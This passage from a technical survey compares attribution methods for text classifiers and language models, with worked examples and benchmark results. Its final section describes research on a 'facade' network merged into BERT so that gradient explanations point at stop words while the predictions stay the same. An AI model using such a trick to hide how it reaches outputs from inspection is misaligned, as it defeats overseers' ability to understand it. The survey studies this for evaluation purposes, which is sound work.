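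Because attention is held fixed, the graph also doesn't explain why the model attends to a particular token. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that the model attended to it because it followed "Aunt". In a multiple-choice question, the graph similarly omitted how the model recognised the correct option. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the graphs to explain attention patterns in terms of pairs of features. Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability research, has published replications and extensions of the original method by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI.

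Even a graph without errors would describe the replacement model, which might reach the same outputs as the original by a different route. Ameisen and colleagues therefore switched off features in the original model, one at a time, on 20 prompts. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. In a broader comparison, changes to the two models had similar effects one layer later, but the differences grew quickly over further layers, so short stretches of a path are more trustworthy than long ones.

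### Carrying a decomposition forward

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, need no replacement model. They split the numbers inside the original transformer into one part per word and carry the parts through a forward pass:

1. At the start, each word's embedding belongs entirely to that word.
2. Normalisation multiplies every part by the same factors as the whole list.
3. Attention moves each part between positions with the actual attention weights, and the skip connection adds the result to what that word already had there.
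4. In the small networks, each hidden unit's output has to be divided among the words. If cᵢ is the amount that word i's part adds to the unit's total, its share is exp(cᵢ) / Σₖ exp(cₖ).
5. After the last layer, the output weights turn each part into a score. The scores add up to the output score for the predicted word.

The parts add up exactly at every step, but they would do so with any shares that sum to 1, and the softmax in step 4 is an odd way to choose them. If one word adds 2 to a hidden unit's total and nine others add nothing, those nine together still receive 55% of the unit's output. A word that lowered the total also gets a positive share. In a ReLU network, the shares also depend on the unit's scale, because rescaling the unit multiplies every cᵢ.

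Hong and colleagues chose softmax because it was better at finding important words in a test with Llama-2-7b, a language model, and factual prompts such as "Audible.com is owned by". Masking the 10% of tokens (words or parts of words) with the highest softmax scores changed the probability of the right answer by 80.8% on average, compared with 59.4% when they divided each hidden unit's output in proportion to the contributions instead. However, softmax scores are harder to interpret as contributions.

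The DePass experiment closest to classification used a linear classifier trained on a language model's activations to recognise untruthful text. The model received a question together with a false statement. DePass identified the words most responsible for an "untruthful" classification, and the model answered again with those words masked. The false statements had lowered Llama-2-7b's accuracy on one set of questions from 57.52% to 10.16%. Masking with DePass raised it to 43.13%, compared with 25.68% for an earlier method that masks the words at the positions the classifier flags.

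DePass beat the earlier method on that set with all six models tested. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it was less accurate than the earlier method with both Qwen2 models (51.90% against 60.10%, and 64.87% against 68.42%). These accuracies measure the language model's answers, so they are only indirect evidence of how well DePass explains the classifier.

### Passing credit back through every component

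In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) work backwards from the output. They treat attention heads and small networks as lookups that select among entries. A head's entries are the positions it attends to, and a small network's entries are its hidden units.

Each component's credit starts as the amount it adds directly to the output score. The calculation divides this credit among the component's entries, which are hidden units or attended positions, in proportion to how much each one added to the component's output. It then divides each entry's credit among the earlier components that produced the entry. A hidden unit's credit goes to the components that contributed to its total. An attended position's credit splits into three equal parts, for the components that produced the query, the key and the value. The two divisions repeat until all the credit has reached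 the embeddings.

The query and key parts credit words for directing attention, which DePass and the original attribution graphs do not do. But the equal split is a convention that Chen and colleagues do not derive from the network.

When contributions nearly cancel, their sum is close to zero, and dividing a score in proportion to them produces very large shares. Chen and colleagues therefore keep the absolute value of each denominator at or above 0.8 times the sum of the absolute contributions. Like ε in relevance propagation, this floor absorbs some of the score. In a check on 15 prompts, the method without the floor ranked words no better than chance.

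All these rules apply to the two-word network if its hidden units stand for the features or for one small network. The results are original calculations.

| Method | "not" | "good" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated path score | −5 | 6 | 1 |
| Influence in an attribution graph | 0.44 | 0.56 | 1 |
| DePass | −1.18 | 2.18 | 1 |
| Recursive attribution by Chen and colleagues | −0.125 | 0.75 | 0.625 |

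All the methods rank "good" first, but they differ in how much weight they give "not". DePass leaves out the 4 that "good" gains through unit 2, because a softmax share cannot be negative. The recursive method keeps the signs, but the floor shrinks both scores, so they fall short of the class score.

Chen and colleagues tested their method only on next-word prediction. On 300 sentences, they set GPT-2 small's word embeddings to zero one at a time, once from the highest score to the lowest and once in reverse, and measured the area between the two probability curves. A larger area means a better ranking. Their method scored 0.085, and Information Flow Routes, which traces the size of contributions but not their sign, scored 0.084. Two versions of relevance propagation adapted to transformers scored 0.066 and 0.049, and a random ranking scored −0.001. The new method therefore performs about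 as well as the best existing one on this test, with the advantage that it also provides signs and named paths.

They also tried dividing credit by activation alone, using the attention weight or the hidden value and ignoring what the entry added to the output. This differs from the activation-weighted path score, which keeps the edge weights, but both assume that a highly active unit must be important. The marker at the start of a text often receives a lot of attention while adding almost nothing to a head's output. The activation rule gave this marker the highest score of any token in 32% of prompts about people's names, 18% of factual prompts and 4% of general sentences, while the rule based on contributions never did.

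The prompts about names came from a task that GPT-2 small performs by a known mechanism. Earlier researchers had found the mechanism by changing parts of the model and measuring the effect. In "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", some heads detect the repeated name and others use that signal to suppress it, so the model answers "Alice". Chen and colleagues looked for three known connections between groups of heads, leaving out heads in the first layer. Each connection appeared in at least 95% of their traces, with a median rank of 3 or better, and ran through the expected query, key or value.

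Chen and colleagues had to leave out first-layer heads because these received high credit in every prompt, whether or not a name was repeated. When they replaced the repeated name with a new one, the known components in the third to seventh layers appeared among the sources of credit 30 to 70 percentage points less often, while first-layer components appeared about as often as before. They compare the first layer to a bias term, which contributes to every output but does not explain why one prompt gets a different answer from another. Separating the first-layer components from those that respond to the repetition required a matched prompt without it, and no such prompt is available for many texts.

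The method also assumes that normalisation comes before each attention step and feed-forward network, as in GPT-2. The original BERT, the most widely studied transformer classifier, normalises after adding each output to the skip connection. It would need a different decomposition, so the results do not yet extend to it.

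## Tests of path and gradient scores against each other

Researchers usually compare attribution methods by changing a text according to each method's scores and running the classifier again. In a deletion test, they remove the highest-scoring words first, and a quick fall in the class score means that the method found words the prediction depended on.

In the two-word network, deleting "good" from "not good" lowers the class score by 6, which matches the gated path score for "good". Deleting "not" raises the class score by 1 instead of 5, because unit 2 switches off. The table shows the first word to delete under each method.

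| Method | "not" | "good" | First word deleted | Class score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated path score | −5 | 6 | "good" | −5 |
| Activation-weighted path score | −3 | 10 | "good" | −5 |
| Gradient saliency | 5 | 3 | "not" | 2 |

The gated path scores beat gradient saliency here, but so do the activation-weighted scores, whose sizes have no clear meaning. The test depends only on how the scores rank the words. Deletion effects cannot replace attributions, because each effect includes the whole interaction between the two words. The effects −1 and 6 therefore add up to 5, not to the class score of 1.

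### Removing the top words or keeping only them

In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) credit the 2020 benchmark ERASER with making two related measures standard. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted class's probability when the top words are removed, and should be large. Sufficiency is the drop when only the top words are kept, and should be small.

The network gives "not good" a 0.73 probability of being positive. If the explanation selects "good", removing that word lowers the probability to 0.007, so comprehensiveness is 0.72. Keeping only "good" raises the probability to 0.88, so sufficiency is −0.15, which is better than zero, the nominally perfect score. If the explanation selects "not" instead, comprehensiveness is −0.15 and sufficiency is 0.72.

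In longer texts, the measures can disagree. Suppose a review contains "excellent" and "superb", and either word is enough for a positive prediction. Removing "excellent" changes nothing, so its comprehensiveness is zero, but keeping only "excellent" preserves the prediction. If the classifier needs both words, removing "excellent" changes the prediction, but keeping only "excellent" is not enough to preserve it.

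### Relevance propagation on news topics

Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, ran an early deletion test on text. They trained a convolutional network with 800 two-word filters to sort posts into 20 newsgroups, and it reached 80.19% accuracy. They ran the deletion test on the 4,963 test posts with at least 100 words, and deleted words by setting their embeddings to zero.

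One study compared relevance propagation with the squared L2 norm of each word's gradient. Squaring the norm does not change how words are ranked, so for ranking this is the same as ordinary gradient saliency. On posts that the network had classified correctly, deleting the highest-scoring words first lowered accuracy faster with relevance propagation than with gradients, and both lowered it faster than deleting words in random order.

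In misclassified posts, deleting the words that relevance propagation scored lowest for the correct topic raised accuracy, because those words counted against that topic. Deleting the words that gradient saliency scored lowest had less effect than deleting random words. Gradient norms are unsigned, so the lowest scores belong to words with little effect in either direction and can't be used to find opposing evidence.

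A year later, Arras and colleagues repeated the experiments with filters covering one, two and three words, and relevance propagation again did best. It also did best in a new test that deleted the words supporting the wrong topic from misclassified posts. Yet the methods often ranked the same word highest. For the network with two-word filters, their top word was the same in 81.9% of 1,165 posts, but their top four words were the same in only 4.0%.

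These experiments are good evidence that signed scores were better than unsigned ones on these networks. They are weaker evidence about the propagation rule itself, because Arras and colleagues did not test gradient times input. In a ReLU network, relevance propagation differs from gradient times input mainly in how it treats biases, which they spread evenly over each unit's inputs. Their way of deleting words also suited relevance propagation, because they set each deleted word's embedding to zero, and gradient times input estimates the effect of that change.

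### Hybrid documents

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, object that deleting words leaves syntactically broken text, so they kept every sentence intact. They shuffled the sentences of a test set, joined them ten at a time and ran the classifier on each hybrid document. If the classifier labelled a hybrid as a post about electronics, an explanation earned a point when the word it scored highest for that class came from an electronics post.

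They tested five kinds of network on Yelp reviews and newsgroup posts. The table gives the proportion of points earned for two of them.

| Method | LSTM, Yelp | LSTM, news | Convolutional, Yelp | Convolutional, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model of substrings | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
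| Gradient times input | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Gradient saliency, L2 norm | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Random word | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.21 |

All the gradient figures here come from derivatives of the class score. In the convolutional networks, relevance propagation and gradient times input gave the same results to two decimal places, as expected from their equivalence in ReLU networks. Their results differed in the LSTM, which has other non-linear functions. Gradient saliency was the weakest method, and for the LSTM on Yelp it did worse than choosing a word at random. This is probably because its scores have no sign. A hybrid review usually contains strong words for both classes, and the gradient norm can be large for either kind.

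Poerner and colleagues developed the method in the first row, which runs the classifier on 3,000 random substrings of one to six words and fits a linear model to the class scores. It did best on hybrid documents but did poorly on a second test, in which networks read a sentence up to its verb and predicted whether the verb would be singular or plural. In "the link provided by the editor above", the most relevant word should be the subject, "link". Over about 1.4 million correctly predicted sentences, relevance propagation chose the subject 86% of the time for the LSTM, gradient times input 73% and gradient saliency 63%. The substring method cannot connect a verb to a subject ten words earlier, because its substrings have at most six words. It chose the subject 67% of the time, barely better than the 66% from always choosing the last word before the verb.

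Poerner and colleagues also describe a deletion test by Ancona and colleagues on a sentiment LSTM, in which gradient times input tied for first place and relevance propagation ranked lower. In their own implementation of relevance propagation, Poerner and colleagues treated the LSTM's gates as fixed weights, while Ancona and colleagues also passed relevance to the gates. A result for relevance propagation on an LSTM therefore applies only to the treatment of the gates that was tested.

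Hybrid documents keep sentences intact, but tests that use them assume that the evidence for a class is in the sentences taken from documents of that class. A positive review can contain a negative sentence, and a classifier can learn from the wrong words. In the newsgroup data, 11 of the 13 appearances of the surname "Kolstad" are in electronics posts, so a classifier may treat the name as evidence for electronics. If the name appeared in a sentence from another group and decided the prediction, a faithful explanation would highlight it and be marked wrong.

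Poerner and colleagues accept that such errors make the absolute figures unreliable, but argue that comparisons between methods remain valid. That is reasonable for a gap as large as 0.79 against 0.25, but less convincing for small gaps, because these errors lower a method's score when it correctly exposes a classifier's mistake.

### Planted shortcuts

A researcher who plants the evidence knows where it is. Bastings and colleagues added artificial tokens to copies of real texts and set each copy's label according to the tokens. The modified training sets were 20% larger than the originals. They used three rules:

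- **Single token:** one token indicates class 0 and another indicates class 1.
- **Token in context:** the same tokens indicate the class only if a third token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are present, and whichever comes first indicates the class.

They then checked that the classifiers had learned the rules. On test texts that all contained a shortcut, classifiers trained on the modified data were at least 99.7% accurate. Classifiers trained on the original data were 50% accurate, no better than guessing, so nothing else in those texts revealed the label.

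An explanation should therefore rank the planted tokens first. With one planted token, precision is the share of texts in which that token ranks first. With two, precision is the share of the top two places that planted tokens occupy. Bastings and colleagues applied each of the three rules to two sets of film reviews and a set of comments labeled for toxicity, producing nine datasets. The averages below are calculated from their results.

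| Method | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency, L2 norm | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| Gradient times input | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zero | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Integrated gradients, unknown or masked words as baseline | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| LIME with 3,000 altered texts | 0.85 | 0.83 |

LIME masks random words in many copies of a text and fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs. The integrated gradients figures use class scores, not probabilities. The tests did not include relevance propagation.

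The two simplest methods, gradient times input and the L2 norm, rank in opposite orders on the LSTM and BERT. Gradient times input beat the L2 norm on seven of the nine LSTM datasets and tied on one. On BERT, the L2 norm was far ahead on all nine. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's skip connections make its gradients less noisy, which could explain why the L2 norm did better on BERT, but not why gradient times input did so much worse.

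Their second measure is how far down the ranking one has to go to find every planted token. For single tokens in the longer film reviews, gradient times input on BERT ranked the planted token first in 59% of texts, but the token's average rank across all texts was 106, so its average rank in the remaining 41% must have been about 257. A random order gave an average rank of 120, which implies texts of about 240 tokens, so in the misses the planted token was usually at or near the bottom. The same calculation gives the same result for the shorter reviews and the toxicity data.

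Gradient times input therefore often gave the planted token in BERT a large score with the wrong sign. This explains how the L2 norm, which ignores signs, could do so well. Ranking the gradient times input scores by absolute value might have made the method look much better.

Of all these tests, planted shortcuts provide the clearest known answer, but their evidence is unusual because the planted tokens decide the class by themselves, whereas the evidence in an ordinary review is spread over many words that partly cancel. A method could also do well on one shortcut and poorly on another. For the LSTM, gradient times input had a precision of 1 on single tokens in the longer film reviews but 0.35 on tokens in context. Each result comes from a single training run.

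### The same gradient, reduced in different ways

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, found a similar pattern with a deletion test. They trained convolutional networks, LSTMs and BERT on film reviews, tweets and e-SNLI, a set of sentence pairs for which the classifier decides whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. They masked from 0% to 100% of the words in steps of 10%, starting with the highest-ranked, and measured the area under the performance curve. A smaller area means performance fell sooner, so lower is better. These are the results for BERT.

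| Ranking of the words | Sentence pairs | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 38.0 | 49.1 | 39.3 |
| Gradient times input, L2 norm | 37.1 | 50.2 | 37.0 |
| Gradient times input, average | 57.0 | 64.5 | 55.5 |
| Random | 56.1 | 49.3 | 56.5 |

The methods in the second and third rows both multiply the derivative by the input value for each embedding dimension. The second then takes the norm of these products, and the third takes their average. Because all embeddings have the same number of dimensions, averaging ranks words exactly as summing does, so the third method corresponds to gradient times input as defined earlier. It did about as well as a random order on sentence pairs and tweets, and worse on film reviews. The method using the norm was the best for BERT on two of the three tasks.

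For the film reviews, neither norm beat the random order by a meaningful amount. The results varied by about nine points between BERT models trained from different random starting points.

On convolutional networks, these results conflict with the earlier ones. For sentence pairs, the unsigned L2 norm of the gradient scored better than the averaged gradient times input (34.2 against 47.1, where lower is better). In the newsgroup experiments, signed relevance propagation had scored better than unsigned gradients. The tasks differed, and Atanasova and colleagues removed words by inserting a mask token, whereas Arras and colleagues used zeros. Gradient times input does not estimate the effect of inserting a mask token, which may explain the conflict, but confirming this would take an experiment that changed only the method of removal.

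A label such as "average" can also refer to different calculations. The averaged plain gradient scored 37.98 for BERT on sentence pairs, almost the same as its L2 norm at 38.01, but in the shortcut experiments a signed average found far fewer planted tokens than the norm did. The most plausible explanation is that Atanasova and colleagues averaged absolute values, which would make their "average" close to an L1 norm.

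Atanasova and colleagues conclude that gradient-based explanations are best overall, based on an average of five properties that include agreement with words people marked as evidence. Only the deletion results bear on faithfulness, and they support some gradient variants but not others.

### Random words as a yardstick

Removing many words from a text usually weakens a classifier's prediction, whichever words they are, so a high comprehensiveness score may be poor evidence that an explanation is good. Basu and Chakraborty address this by comparing each explanation with 50 random sets of the same number of words.

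Their test keeps the top 20% of the tokens and removes or replaces the rest, so it is a form of sufficiency. With s for the model's score for its prediction, it measures:

retained share = [s(top words) − s(empty text)] / [s(full text) − s(empty text)]

In one example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a positive score of 0.78 and an empty text 0.50, a difference of 0.28. If the explanation selects "gorgeous" and "seductive", and these words alone score 0.72, they score 0.22 above the empty text. The retained share is then 0.22 / 0.28, or 79%. If that beats 46 of the 50 random sets of words, the explanation's win rate is 92%. A useless explanation would have a win rate of about 50%.

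In very short texts, even the best explanation cannot win 100% of its comparisons with random sets of words, because a random set may contain the same words and a tie does not count as a win. For example, if "good" is the correct one-word choice in "not good", a random choice matches it half the time, so the correct choice wins only half its comparisons.

Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, including versions of GPT-2, Llama, Qwen and Mistral. The four English tasks used short film reviews, long film reviews, news topics and sentence pairs from e-SNLI, with 500 texts each. They scored words by gradients and by attention averaged over all layers and heads. They do not say how they reduced each gradient to one number, a choice that made a large difference in the earlier tests.

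With the remaining 80% of the tokens deleted, the explanation did worse than random in 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and method. Fourteen of these used gradients (half of all the gradient combinations) and four used attention. In one short review, the gradient ranked "a" highest and missed "gorgeous".

Nine of the 18 are not clear failures, because their win rates were between 45% and 50% and a new sample of texts might put them above 50%. The lowest win rate was 29.5%, for GPT-2 with gradients on sentence pairs. In a separate experiment with different prompts, GPT-2 classified only 31% to 34% of these pairs correctly, about the same as guessing among three classes. When a model cannot do the task, there may be little for an explanation to identify. Gradient win rates in that experiment were 14.7%, 24.0% and 68.6% for three wordings of the prompt.

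Gradients also had the highest win rate in the test, 97.2% on sentence pairs with Llama 3.1. The results therefore don't support a general ranking of attention and gradients, although attention did better on short reviews for every model.

Basu and Chakraborty repeated the test with a different way of removing words, which they call retrieval infill. It replaces the unselected tokens with tokens from other texts, excluding tokens that indicate a class. Some win rates for attention changed a great deal.

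| Model and task | Deletion | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, sentence pairs | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2, long film reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| DeepSeek, short film reviews | 62.2% | 53.9% |
| Qwen 2.5, sentence pairs | 77.3% | 77.5% |

The first row has the largest change, 44 percentage points. For the same model and task, gradients stayed at about 83%, so attention was slightly ahead under deletion and far behind under replacement. Such a large change was unusual, and the median gap on the shorter texts was 1.7 points. In five of the 28 attention comparisons, the change moved the win rate across 55%, the level above which Basu and Chakraborty count a result as positive evidence.

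They recommend reporting both results and treating any difference between them as uncertainty about the explanation. Agreement between two methods of removal is stronger evidence than either result alone, though both methods could share the same bias.

They also compared win rates with human judgement. For three of the models on sentence pairs, an explanation's win rate had a correlation below 0.04 in absolute value with its overlap with words people had marked. The samples were large enough to detect a correlation of about 0.14 but not a much weaker one. This fits the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility, at least for this task.

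### The objection to unnatural text

Basu and Chakraborty credit Hase and colleagues (2021) with the objection that deletion tests mix two effects. The output may change because the evidence has gone, which is the only effect that helps evaluate the explanation, or because the classifier responds unpredictably to text unlike its training data. A classifier trained on complete reviews, for example, may never have processed a text like "gorgeous seductive".

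Replacing a word with a special token does not solve the problem. In *MASE*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue that the choice of replacement is a hidden setting that makes results inconsistent. The experiments with GPT-2 support this: on 100 short film reviews, the win rate for attention was 59.8% with deletion but about 13% with either of two replacement tokens. GPT-2 did not learn to handle masks in training, and Basu and Chakraborty report that masking made its outputs degenerate.

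Retrieval infill keeps the length of the text and uses ordinary words, but the result is still not a sentence. In the film example, the text becomes "gorgeous a seductive an". The inserted words can also be evidence for a class. In a check of 490 texts, 3.7% contained such words, with no significant effect on the win rates. The filter had missed topic words in the news data altogether.

Another remedy is to train the classifier to cope with missing words. Basu and Chakraborty describe F-Fidelity, a 2025 method that fine-tunes the classifier on altered texts before testing the explanation. They object that this evaluates a changed classifier rather than the one in use, and that it takes hours for each combination of model and dataset. The first objection is more serious, because fine-tuning may change which words the classifier relies on. The same objection applies to tests that retrain the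 classifier after each round of deletions. Bastings and colleagues mention one such study, in which Madsen and colleagues (2021) tested LSTMs and found that the performance of explanation methods depended on the task.

A third approach keeps every word but removes part of its embedding. In *Looking Deeper into Deep Learning Model*, Xiong, Ni'mah and colleagues (2018) set whole embedding dimensions to zero for every word in a text, starting with the dimensions that had the highest total attribution. They point out that deleting a word also affects its neighbours, because a convolutional filter reads several words at once. The newsgroup experiments are consistent with this, since networks with two-word and three-word filters lost accuracy faster than the network with one-word filters.

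On positive Yelp reviews, removing the 100 dimensions ranked highest by relevance propagation lowered accuracy to 6.7%, compared with 97.9% for those ranked highest by signed gradients and 96.3% for random dimensions. On negative reviews, accuracy stayed at 97.7% with relevance propagation, slightly above the 96.6% for random dimensions. Relevance propagation therefore had a large advantage for only one of the two classes. The test also ranks embedding dimensions, not words, so a method could do well on it and still highlight the wrong phrase.

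### Relevance propagation in newer models

The older comparisons that favored relevance propagation used convolutional and recurrent networks, and more recent tests often omit the method. *ICE* has no results for it. *Contrast-CAT* (2025) tests explanations of text classifiers built on DistilBERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and Llama-2 by deleting words in order of relevance, both from most to least and from least to most. Its five rival methods use attention weights or activations, so the results do not show how relevance propagation compares.

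Existing results for transformers conflict. In the next-word test by Chen and colleagues described earlier, two versions of relevance propagation ranked words less well than the recursive method and Information Flow Routes. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) reports that relevance propagation was the most faithful of the methods compared on every architecture. Two of its three models are built on the language models Gemma 2 and Pythia, but their inputs describe gene activity in a cell, not ordinary text. The researchers also used the same masking test to choose the best propagation rules for each model, which gives relevance propagation an advantage over any method they did not tune the same way.

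Software is becoming less of an obstacle to a direct comparison. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents a version of relevance propagation that works on a network's basic operations and needs no special code for each design. It handled all but one of 31,465 operations in 15 models, including Llama 3.2 and Mamba. Researchers can therefore compare relevance propagation, gradient times input and the L2 norm on the same current classifier, using the same texts and more than one way of removing words.

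## Why path and gradient explanations can mislead

An explanation can mislead because it describes the classifier wrongly, or because it correctly describes a classifier that behaves unexpectedly. A better attribution method would help only with the first problem.

### Gates that switch

Gated path scores and gradients treat every gate as fixed in its current state. Suppose the embedding t of "not" in the two-word network shrinks from 1 to 0 while the embedding of "good" stays at 2. The total in unit 2 is 3t − 2, so its gate closes when t falls to 2/3.

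| Value of t | Gate of unit 2 | Class score | Derivative with respect to t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −5 |
| Just above 2/3 | 1 | 2.67 | −5 |
| Just below 2/3 | 0 | 2.67 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

As "not" disappears, the class score rises to 2.67 and then falls to 2. The gradient for the full text matches the derivative for the first third of this change and has the wrong sign for the rest. Averaging the derivative over the whole change gives 1/3 × (−5) + 2/3 × 1 = −1, the exact effect of the word. Integrated gradients gives the same result if the baseline is the text with only "not" missing, but each word then needs its own baseline, and the word scores no longer add up to the class score.

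Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, point out that a gradient predicts the effect of removing a word only if the model is roughly linear between the input with the word and the input without it, and that ordinary training does not encourage this. The error comes from using a correct derivative to predict large changes.

Path scores also miss the potential effect of units that are off. For "good" alone, unit 2 adds nothing to the scores, so they don't show that adding "not" would switch it on. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, found a similar asymmetry inside the language model GPT-2 Small. They changed the sentiment of sentences and tested whether attribution scores could identify the internal features whose activation had changed. The result was 0.79 when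 they inserted a sentiment clause and 0.52 when they deleted the only sentiment word, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Saturation

A word can matter even when small changes to it have no effect. For example, the score of the review in which either "excellent" or "superb" is enough for a positive prediction could be 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are 1 if the words are present. With both words present, the ReLU's input is negative and both derivatives are 0, so gradient saliency and gradient times input give both words a score of 0. Deleting one word at a time also gives both words a score of 0, because the remaining word keeps the review's score at 1.

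Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives each word 0.5. Nothing is wrong with the classifier, since a review can easily contain more evidence than the classifier needs. The mistake is to read a zero derivative as proof that a word played no part. Integrated gradients avoids this problem, but its scores depend on how the network behaves far from the actual text, which causes other problems.

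### Cancelling paths

A gated path score can be small because a word has little effect on any path, or because large effects on different paths cancel. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) separates the two cases by splitting the edge weights by sign. It proves that each derivative in a ReLU network equals the total over positive paths minus the total over negative paths, which are those with an odd number of negative weights. In the two-word network, the totals are 1 and 6 for "not", giving a derivative of −5, and 3 and 0 for "good", giving a derivative of 3.

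The separate positive and negative totals can show how fragile a score is. Suppose one word has totals of +50 and −49, and another has +1 and 0. Both have a derivative of 1. If an edit elsewhere in the text closes gates that carry a tenth of each positive total, the first word's derivative falls to −4, while the second's falls only to 0.9.

However, the totals depend on how the network implements its function. Adding two identical hidden units with outgoing weights of 10 and −10 leaves every output unchanged but increases both totals for any word that reaches those units while they are on. Large totals may therefore come from redundant units rather than closely balanced evidence. The difference between the totals is still the correct derivative. The only problem is that readers can't tell from this one number what produced it.

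### Biases that belong to no word

A method that reports only word scores must either leave out the bias terms of the exact expansion or divide them among the words. Suppose two words contribute 2 and −1 to a hidden unit with a bias of 3, and the unit's value of 4 is also the class score.

| Treatment of the bias | First word | Second word | Unassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept separate, as in gated path scores | 2 | −1 | 3 |
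| Divided evenly | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Divided in proportion to the contributions | 8 | −4 | 0 |

The second word lowers the class score, but dividing the bias evenly gives that word a positive attribution score. Dividing the bias in proportion keeps the signs here but makes both words' attribution scores four times as large. These errors come from the explanation, since the network never assigns a bias to a word.

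Reporting the bias separately is more accurate, but a bias affects the class score only while its unit is on, which depends partly on the words. Integrated gradients with an empty text as the baseline credits the words with any bias effects they switch on or off, and leaves only the empty text's score unassigned.

The choice of zero point also matters, as the shifted embeddings showed. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) reports the same problem with images of handwritten digits. Shifting all the pixel values changed the gradient-times-input attributions but not the gradients. Integrated gradients attributions also stayed the same when the baseline shifted with the pixels.

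### Rules that keep only positive contributions

Some versions of relevance propagation pass relevance only to inputs that made a positive contribution. With the same symbols as before, the rule is:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rⱼ × max(aᵢwⱼᵢ, 0) / Σₖ max(aₖwⱼₖ, 0)

For "not good", unit 2 lowers the class score, so unit 1 receives all the relevance and passes 1/3 of it to "not" and 2/3 to "good". As a result, "not" appears to support the positive class, although its gated path score is −5.

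Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, show that the problem is worse in deep networks, where the explanation can become almost independent of the class being explained. The fractions for each layer form a matrix with no negative entries, and the backward pass multiplies these matrices together. As the number of layers grows, the product approaches a rank-one matrix, whose columns are all multiples of the same list of numbers. Multiplying this matrix by any starting relevances gives a multiple of that list. The choice of class can then change the scale or sign of the scores, but not their relative sizes.

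A made-up network with two units per layer shows how this happens. In every layer, the first unit passes 0.8 of its relevance to the first unit below and 0.2 to the second, while the second unit passes 0.3 to the first and 0.7 to the second. Class A starts with all its relevance on the first unit and class B with all of it on the second.

| Layers passed | Relevance for class A | Relevance for class B |
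|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| 1 | 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.30 and 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.65 and 0.35 | 0.525 and 0.475 |
| 10 | 0.6004 and 0.3996 | 0.5994 and 0.4006 |

Each layer halves the difference between the classes. Negative entries could push the two lists apart again.

The theorem applies to an infinite sequence of matrices that approaches a limit, provided the limit has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. Real networks have a finite number of layers, so Sixt and colleagues measured how quickly convergence happens. Using 200 images and three image classifiers, they started the backward pass from pairs of random relevance vectors and measured the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. In a network with only six layers, the median similarity for the positive-only rule was above 0.999999. For one photograph, the explanations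 for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical.

Gradients, integrated gradients and methods that only change the input, such as LIME, avoid this convergence. So does the basic relevance rule, because it is equivalent to gradient times input in these networks. DeepLIFT avoids it by letting positive and negative relevance influence each other, and it converged too when Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction. A common fix uses the basic rule in the last layers and positive contributions in the earlier ones. On VGG-16, changing the class then changed the explanation's coarse emphasis but not its finer details.

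All these experiments used images. A convolutional text classifier with a single filter layer is too shallow for much convergence, but a transformer has many more layers. The influence scores in attribution graphs also multiply normalised edge weights that are never negative. The scores also count short paths, which limits the effect, but the theorem is a reason to check whether long paths still distinguish between outputs.

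The final scores may also hide differences in the backward calculation. *Playing the Network Backward* compares the whole distribution of paths in a trained network with the distribution after some of the network's weights are randomised. The distance between these distributions distinguished the two networks even when their attribution maps looked alike. The fault therefore lies in the propagation rule and the map it produces rather than in the classifier.

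### Networks built to mislead

A function can have a large derivative even though its output barely changes. For example, 0.01 × sin(1000x) always lies between −0.01 and 0.01, but its derivative reaches 10. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, used this property to hide how text classifiers made their predictions.

They trained a small transformer, the facade, to favor no class but to have large derivatives for chosen words, either the first word of the text or stop words such as "the" and "of". They then added the facade's outputs to those of a BERT classifier. The two networks can be stored as one, with zeros in the weight matrices wherever they don't connect. The combined network is the same size as the larger standard version of BERT and runs on the same code.

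Adding the stop-word facade lowered accuracy on film reviews only from 92.7% to 92.2%. Wang and colleagues report that the merged and original classifiers made the same predictions for 99% of reviews and 98% of sentence pairs. The table shows how often a stop word had the highest score. For the last column, they first trained the original classifier to have small derivatives.

| Method and task | Original | With facade | With facade and smaller original derivatives |
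|---|---|---|---|
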